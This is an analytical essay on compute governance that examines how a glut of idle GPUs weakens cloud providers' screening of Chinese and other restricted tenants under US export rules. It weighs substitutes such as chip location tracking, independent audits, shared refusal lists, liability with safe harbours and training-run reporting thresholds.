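Suppose a bank has lent a provider $10 million, and the provider will default if it loses a doubtful tenant. If the tenant leaves, the bank recovers half its money by selling the chips and loses $5 million. If the tenant stays, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out, and the bank then loses the whole $10 million and suffers further damage, such as a fine. Keeping quiet has the lower expected cost unless that further damage would exceed $40 million. In a glut, the chips might sell for only $2 million. Forcing the tenant out would then lose the bank $8 million, and the further damage would have to exceed $70 million to make that worthwhile.

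For a global bank, trouble with US regulators could easily cost more than that. The Singaporean banks also risk little by being strict, because CreditSights estimates that data centres make up only about 3 to 5 per cent of their lending. A small private fund with most of its money in GPU loans has more reason to keep quiet, and less to lose in the United States if it has no business there. Such funds might replace cautious banks in a downturn, though the one that declined to join the GMI Cloud loan was as cautious as the banks.

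This conflict may appear first in older loans. NDTV Profit reports that the reviews could reveal that some borrowers have breached their loan terms, which would force lenders to deal with possible losses. A lender that finds a breach can demand repayment, which might bankrupt the borrower, or give the borrower time to replace the tenant. Giving time is often sensible, but the tenant keeps using the chips in the meantime.

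Governments in the region are another check on providers, and their interest does not depend on whether chips are scarce. Stan reports that Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce US export controls but will facilitate US checks and act firmly against companies that break local law. A provider that no longer fears Nvidia or its bank would still have to consider that officials might visit. It is unclear how often they would come or whether they would ask for tenants' ownership records.

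### What the February deadline could reveal

Until the licence deadline of 17 February 2027, a Chinese tenant in Johor may be there lawfully. After that, operators must show a licence, drop the tenant or risk breaking the rules, so their behaviour should be easier to interpret than it was in November.

| What might happen | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many operators apply for licences | They know who their tenants are and are willing to tell BIS | BIS learns only about the tenants they choose to name |
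| Few operators apply | Their Chinese tenants have left | They interpret "significant" narrowly, or expect nobody to check |
| Buildings stay full | Western or local customers have taken the space | The old tenants have returned through resellers or new companies |
| Chips stand idle and rents fall | Providers turned Chinese customers away and have yet to replace them | Financial pressure is building, so more providers may be tempted later |

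Prices could help distinguish between these explanations. If Chinese companies really lose access, B300 rents should stay higher in China than abroad. A gap that closed quickly without many licences would suggest that Chinese customers were regaining access to foreign chips. It would not be proof, because a large shipment of smuggled servers or better Chinese chips could also lower rents in China, and new AI models could raise them elsewhere.

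The tenants would provide better evidence. If a data centre replaced a Chinese tenant with a well-known American developer, the change would be easy to explain. A Singapore company formed in January that pays a year in advance and whose parent nobody can identify would deserve a closer look. A new tenant that uses the same machines in much the same way as the old one would also deserve scrutiny, particularly if the work barely stopped between them.

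No outsider has all of this information. Nvidia may have customer lists for neoclouds that recently ordered chips, the banks have their borrowers' answers about who uses the chips, and the operators have the usage records. But a bank that asked a borrower in November could ask again in March, compare the two lists and find out who owns any new customers.

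## What compute-based oversight loses when screening weakens, and what could replace it

The damage a careless provider does depends on what a government needs from it. A provider that never finds out who owns its customers can defeat an export control completely. The same provider would still notice a customer training a model on 40,000 chips, because an order that size takes long negotiations. Carelessness does an intermediate amount of damage to a provider's ability to refuse a particular customer or supply records after an incident.

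### Enforcing export controls

The remote access rule depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent is located, which the provider is best placed to find out. Chip sellers and banks mostly learn this from the provider. If the provider accepts a false answer, its supplier and its bank will record it too, and BIS will see records that agree only because they share a source.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and a third of the power suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. SemiAnalysis's much lower figure of 300 megawatts covered only neoclouds in four Asian countries. For every 10 percentage points of the power China rents abroad that the rule stops, ChinaTalk expects a delay of slightly more than a month in China's frontier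 computing by the end of 2028. If lax providers let a fifth of it continue through resellers, the delay would be about two months shorter. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative and expects the gap in models' abilities to be narrower than the gap in computing power, partly because developers can learn from models that others have built.

Checks on how chips are used matter too. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor data centres that have Chinese tenants, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance according to ChinaTalk. The tenant's ownership is fairly clear, but whether its chips need a licence may depend on whether they are used only to rank videos, which would qualify for the recommender exemption. A landlord that supplies the building and the power can see very little of how the chips are used.

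A government could do some of the work of identifying owners itself. To bill its tenants, a provider has to know their names, who pays and how many chips each one rents. If the law made providers hand over those details, officials could trace the owners through company registers, much as reporters traced Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Officials would lose nothing by finding a Chinese parent. But they would need time, and *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites assessments by the US Government Accountability Office that BIS is already stretched thin by hardware exports alone. BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year, and tracing the tenants of every large foreign data centre would be far more work.

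### Noticing very large training runs

In 2023 Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost at least $350 million. The customer would want the chips in one cluster with very fast connections, and cloud companies often design this kind of cluster for a single client. A provider would therefore know it had such a customer even if it had stopped checking who owned its customers.

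A provider might not tell anyone about a large training run. The federal requirement to report runs above 10²⁶ operations lapsed when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, and a provider that depends on one customer has good reason to keep quiet. The remaining laws put the duty on developers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the thresholds as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires safety evaluations. California's SB 53 requires developers above 10²⁶ operations to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Renting enough H100s to reach California's threshold would cost about $212 million at $2.65 an hour, so the maximum penalty is about half a per cent of the rent. A regulator with access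 to providers' bills could at least check whether a developer had counted its operations honestly.

Weak screening matters more for runs that are big enough to interest a regulator and small enough to be routine for a provider. Take 758 H100s, the smallest number that exceeds the threshold in the remote access rule. Together they can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Real training runs well below peak speed, so assume 35 per cent. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

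7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a fifth of the EU threshold, for about $4.3 million in rent. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters, including 15,000 B200s that Tencent arranged to rent from a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for $1.2 billion, according to Tan. Each row assumes the whole cluster works on a single model, which most clusters don't.

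| Cluster, running for 90 days at 35% of peak | Operations | Compared with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | A fifth of the EU's |
| 3,713 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Equal to the EU's |
| 2,304 B200s (Nscale's chips at Glomfjord) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times the EU's |
| 15,000 B200s (Tencent's contract in Japan) | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | Nine times the EU's, just under California's |
| 37,130 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Equal to California's |

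A customer could reach the EU threshold on paper by renting 758 H100s from each of five providers, but those clusters would train a model less effectively than a single cluster of 3,713. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, and connections between data centres are much slower than those inside one. Developers can let each site work alone for longer between updates, but the model then learns less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which moving from one site to eight wasted about a third of the computing. At that rate, the customer would need about eight clusters of 758 chips to match the single cluster.

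Splitting a training run across eight providers would require all eight to have idle chips at the same time and ask few questions. Each would then see a medium-sized customer buying 2 × 10²⁴ operations and have little reason to report it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judge that such splitting will be hard to detect unless providers share information. But at the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the leading models, and Epoch AI thought it unlikely that such projects would catch up this decade. Several lax providers could therefore hide a mid-sized training run, but probably not one at the frontier.

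### Refusing a particular customer

If a government wants to keep chips from a particular company or criminal, nearly every provider has to refuse that customer, because the customer needs only one to say yes.

Suppose each provider has a 2 per cent chance of accepting a customer it should refuse, and the customer can approach 100 of them, roughly McKinsey's count of neoclouds worldwide. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If a slump doubles each provider's chance of accepting to 4 per cent, the customer's chance rises to 98 per cent. A small customer who keeps trying will probably find a provider in any market, so a slump changes little for them.

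A customer who needs thousands of chips in one place has far fewer providers to try. If only ten could serve it, its chance of success would be about 18 per cent in ordinary times and 34 per cent in the slump. The scarcity of buyers therefore nearly doubles the risk from the customers export officials worry about most. The calculation assumes that providers decide independently, but many depend on Nvidia and on the same group of banks. A single warning could lead them all to refuse a customer, while a fall in rents could leave them all desperate for business.

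Concentration also helps the government. ChinaTalk found that three data centres in Johor, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge Data Centres, hold about 94 per cent of the computing power at the foreign sites with likely Chinese tenants that Epoch AI tracks. The true share is probably lower, because a tracker that looks for large sites will miss small ones. Still, officials who know what happens at those three sites know how much of this computing power is used. When Washington objected to Tencent renting about 100,000 chips from Oracle, it had to persuade only one company, an approach that would not work with thousands of hourly accounts.

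Concentration helps less if one of the few large providers is also in financial trouble. A refused customer would look for an operator with a big empty building, a large loan and no Western tenant, and such an operator would be hard to find in a tight market.

Public blacklists partly make up for weak screening by GPU providers, because landlords, banks and chip sellers check them too. That is why DayOne dropped Megaspeed's subsidiary even while the region was losing tenants. But blacklists cover companies, and the people behind a listed company can register a new one in a few days. Linking the new company to the old one takes the same ownership research that a provider short of buyers would like to skip.

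### Supplying records after an incident

Suppose investigators trace an attack on a hospital to a machine in a rented cluster. Customers usually don't share an AI chip at the same moment, according to Heim and Egan, so the machine and the time should identify a single account. The provider can then supply a name, the payment history and the IP addresses the customer connected from.

If the sign-up checks were poor, the name on the account may be that of a shell company or come from a stolen passport. The provider can't correct the record later, because the customer has gone by then. If a reseller rented the machine, investigators can trace the user only if the reseller kept its own records. ChinaTalk reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. That investigation could run into the same problem.

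Billing data should survive a slump because the provider needs it to get paid, but it may be lost if the provider fails. A bankrupt neocloud may sell its servers and stop paying to store its logs, and its administrators owe their duty to creditors. A government could require every provider to deposit encrypted copies of its customer and billing records with an outside custodian, who would release them only under a court order. This would cost little because the records are small, though the copies would contain any mistakes the provider made. Bank payment records can also help identify whoever funded an account, even if its stated owner is false.

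### Reports from chip sellers

Before shipping, chip sellers already have to ask data centres how they check their tenants. Holland & Knight explains that a foreign server maker that builds American chips into its own machines cannot avoid this duty by arguing that the American content is small.

The Chip Security Act would add a duty that continues after the sale, requiring chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). It is unclear whether chips would count as having reached a company that rents them remotely.

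The burden falls mainly on Nvidia, which would have to run the reporting system and report its own customers. A continuing duty to report suits a slump better than questions asked at the point of sale, because a provider with idle chips may not buy more for years. But after delivery, the seller knows little about tenants unless the provider keeps it informed. Where Nvidia has guaranteed a neocloud's revenue, reporting a tenant could also leave Nvidia paying for the idle chips. A duty to report works only if the penalty for not reporting exceeds that payment.

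### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act is best known for its other provision, which requires exported AI chips to be tracked. In early December 2026 the act was still waiting for Congress to pass the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's staff had told him, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia's decision at the end of November to require its own tracking software at foreign neoclouds supports Foster's account.

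The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year and a choice of methods, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors should instead come at random or with very short notice. An operator who knows the date can move the evidence or borrow enough chips to pass the count.

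Location tracking should keep working in a slump because the signal costs little and doesn't depend on a provider's cash flow, but its coverage might not hold up. The committee's text applies to chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins, so H100s that have been in Malaysia since 2023 would apparently not be covered until they moved. When few providers buy new chips, few tracked chips enter service.

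Location checks can't identify a remote tenant, but they can help an inspector do so. If the inspector knows that a building holds 5,000 chips, the operator has to account for all 5,000. Without that number, the operator could show records for the 3,000 chips rented to respectable customers and leave out the rest.

### Auditors whom the provider does not pay

Audits of GPU providers could follow the model of the Gujarat experiment, with each provider paying a fee into a common fund used to hire the auditors.

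The fee could be small. One cent per hour for each installed chip would raise about $66,000 a year from a site with 758 H100s, less than 0.4 per cent of its revenue if every chip were rented. A site with 10,000 would pay $876,000. If the fee were charged on installed chips, rented or not, the fund's income would not fall as buyers disappeared. A struggling provider would resent another fixed cost, though this one would be small compared with its rent and interest.

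An auditor would trace the owners of a sample of tenants from scratch, then compare the results with the provider's files. The auditor could also try to rent chips through a test company with a suspicious owner and see whether anyone asks about the owner. The first round of audits would give outsiders their first measure of how good the checks are.

Audits should hold up better than the other substitutes when buyers are scarce, because the auditor gains nothing from keeping the tenant. The main difficulty is access. American officials have no general right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, and a supplier can insist on audits only when a provider wants more chips. The host government would have to require them, and some governments may hesitate to help enforce an American rule against companies that pay local taxes.

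### A shared list of refused customers

A customer refused by one GPU provider may try another, as happens with bank branches, so providers could warn one another. They could do this with private set intersection, which Heim and Egan suggested for the related problem of customers who split their work to stay below a threshold. In a common version, each of two providers scrambles its customers' names with its own secret key, then they exchange lists and each scrambles the other's. A name on both lists comes out identical because the order of scrambling makes no difference, while all the other names stay unreadable.

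A shared record of refusals would let a provider check whether another had already turned away an applicant. It would cost little to run. The larger problem is the harm to honest companies, since a start-up that one provider refused by mistake might then be refused by all of them. It would need a way to see its entry and appeal. Competitors who agree on whom to refuse also risk breaking antitrust law, though Heim and Egan thought one-way reporting to the government could reduce that risk.

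The list would work worst in a glut, because providers that check less refuse fewer customers, so the list would grow more slowly just as it became more useful. An open list would even help a desperate provider by naming customers who want chips, have money and have few other places to go. The scrambled version avoids this problem but still fails if a refused customer returns under a new company name. Providers could match the owners' names instead, if they had identified the owners.

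### Liability with a safe harbour

A government could also make providers pay when a forbidden customer gets through, but exempt those that had carried out a defined set of checks. This exemption, known as a safe harbour, addresses the fair complaint that even a careful provider can be fooled.

The provider with 300 idle H100s shows how this could go wrong. When one applicant in twenty was a front for a forbidden company, a perfect check was worth only about $3,000 per applicant to the provider. If a safe harbour protected any provider that ran the check, whatever the check found, a check that never caught anyone would be worth $250,000 per applicant. It would remove the expected loss of $5 million on each front, and the provider would lose no rent because it would turn no one away.

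The safe harbour therefore gives the provider a strong reason to check customers and, if its chips are idle, an almost equally strong reason to check them badly. A provider with a waiting list has no reason to prefer a bad check, because it can replace a front at once, and a good check and a useless one are both worth $250,000 to it. Heim and Egan noted that companies sometimes follow only the letter of the law, and that directors' duties to shareholders encourage this. A regulator could limit the problem by granting the safe harbour only to providers whose files pass an independent re-check.

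Liability also does little to deter a company that is about to fail. A regulator could require each provider to have insurance or a bond before it opens. If a $50 million bond cost 2 per cent a year, the premium would be $1 million, about 14 per cent of the revenue from 300 fully rented H100s. That exceeds the 8 per cent operating profit in McKinsey's model, so it would drive small providers out. Their exit would ease the weakest-provider problem but give the hyperscalers a still larger share of the market. A bond scaled to the number of chips would be fairer, but would also leave less money to pay a penalty.

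### Doubts about compute thresholds

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to watch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats Mueller's position as the strongest sceptical one. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require control over all distributed computing, which is at best unrealistic.

The argument is strongest for small and medium-sized work. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The largest single site held less than 2 per cent of them, and nobody can monitor all the rest. The argument is weaker for leading models, at least for now. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new training methods change how developers can arrange their chips but do not reduce the number they need. Companies with the most chips can adopt the same methods, so they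 should stay ahead.

That could change, because training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. At those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the pace will last, because volunteers and small firms would have to gather an enormous number of chips. If it did last, a compute threshold would still be legally binding, but there would no longer be physical evidence of a breach.

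Another criticism is that the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of danger. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan judges that these are enough to fine-tune a leading model (adapt a finished one) but far too few to train a new one of that class. A cluster of that size could still pass the EU threshold in 90 days by training a single model from scratch. Fine-tuning an open model instead might take a tiny fraction of the operations and produce something more capable. Kryś and colleagues add that fine-tuning, a later stage of development, suits scattered chips especially well.

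This criticism weakens the case for large-run reporting more than the case for customer screening. A provider that knows who its customers are can still enforce a sanction or help the police, whether or not 10²⁵ is a sensible threshold. But the criticism also weakens the case for checking ownership only for the largest customers, and checking everyone would cost far more. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States and Canada, which have to check every customer, spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

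### Fear of surveillance

The opposite worry is that oversight could be too effective. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have preferred data centres in third countries for this reason. He also reports the argument that Washington should keep some Chinese companies on American clouds so that it can watch them.

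A German drug company or a newspaper with sources in Washington might have the same concerns. Heim and Egan answer that a provider needs no access to code or data, because the billing figures it already holds are enough. But those figures can reveal more than this answer suggests. If a start-up triples the number of chips it rents in March, it is probably training a new model, which would be useful information for its rivals.

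The substitutes differ in how much they reveal about tenants. A location signal contains no information about them, and the regional totals that Heim and Egan proposed for smaller customers would not include names. An auditor sees ownership files for a sample of tenants and need not copy them. Sending every tenant's name and payments to a government reveals the most, and officials could later use the records for purposes unrelated to export control. A law could limit that by setting a deletion date and requiring a court order for any other use.

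When a provider has idle chips, it is harder for outsiders to judge why it offers privacy. A provider with a waiting list can insist that customers answer its questions, while one without customers may advertise that it asks none, and some of the people this attracts will be honest. A regulator would need to see the provider's files to know whether it was protecting its customers or trying not to learn about them.
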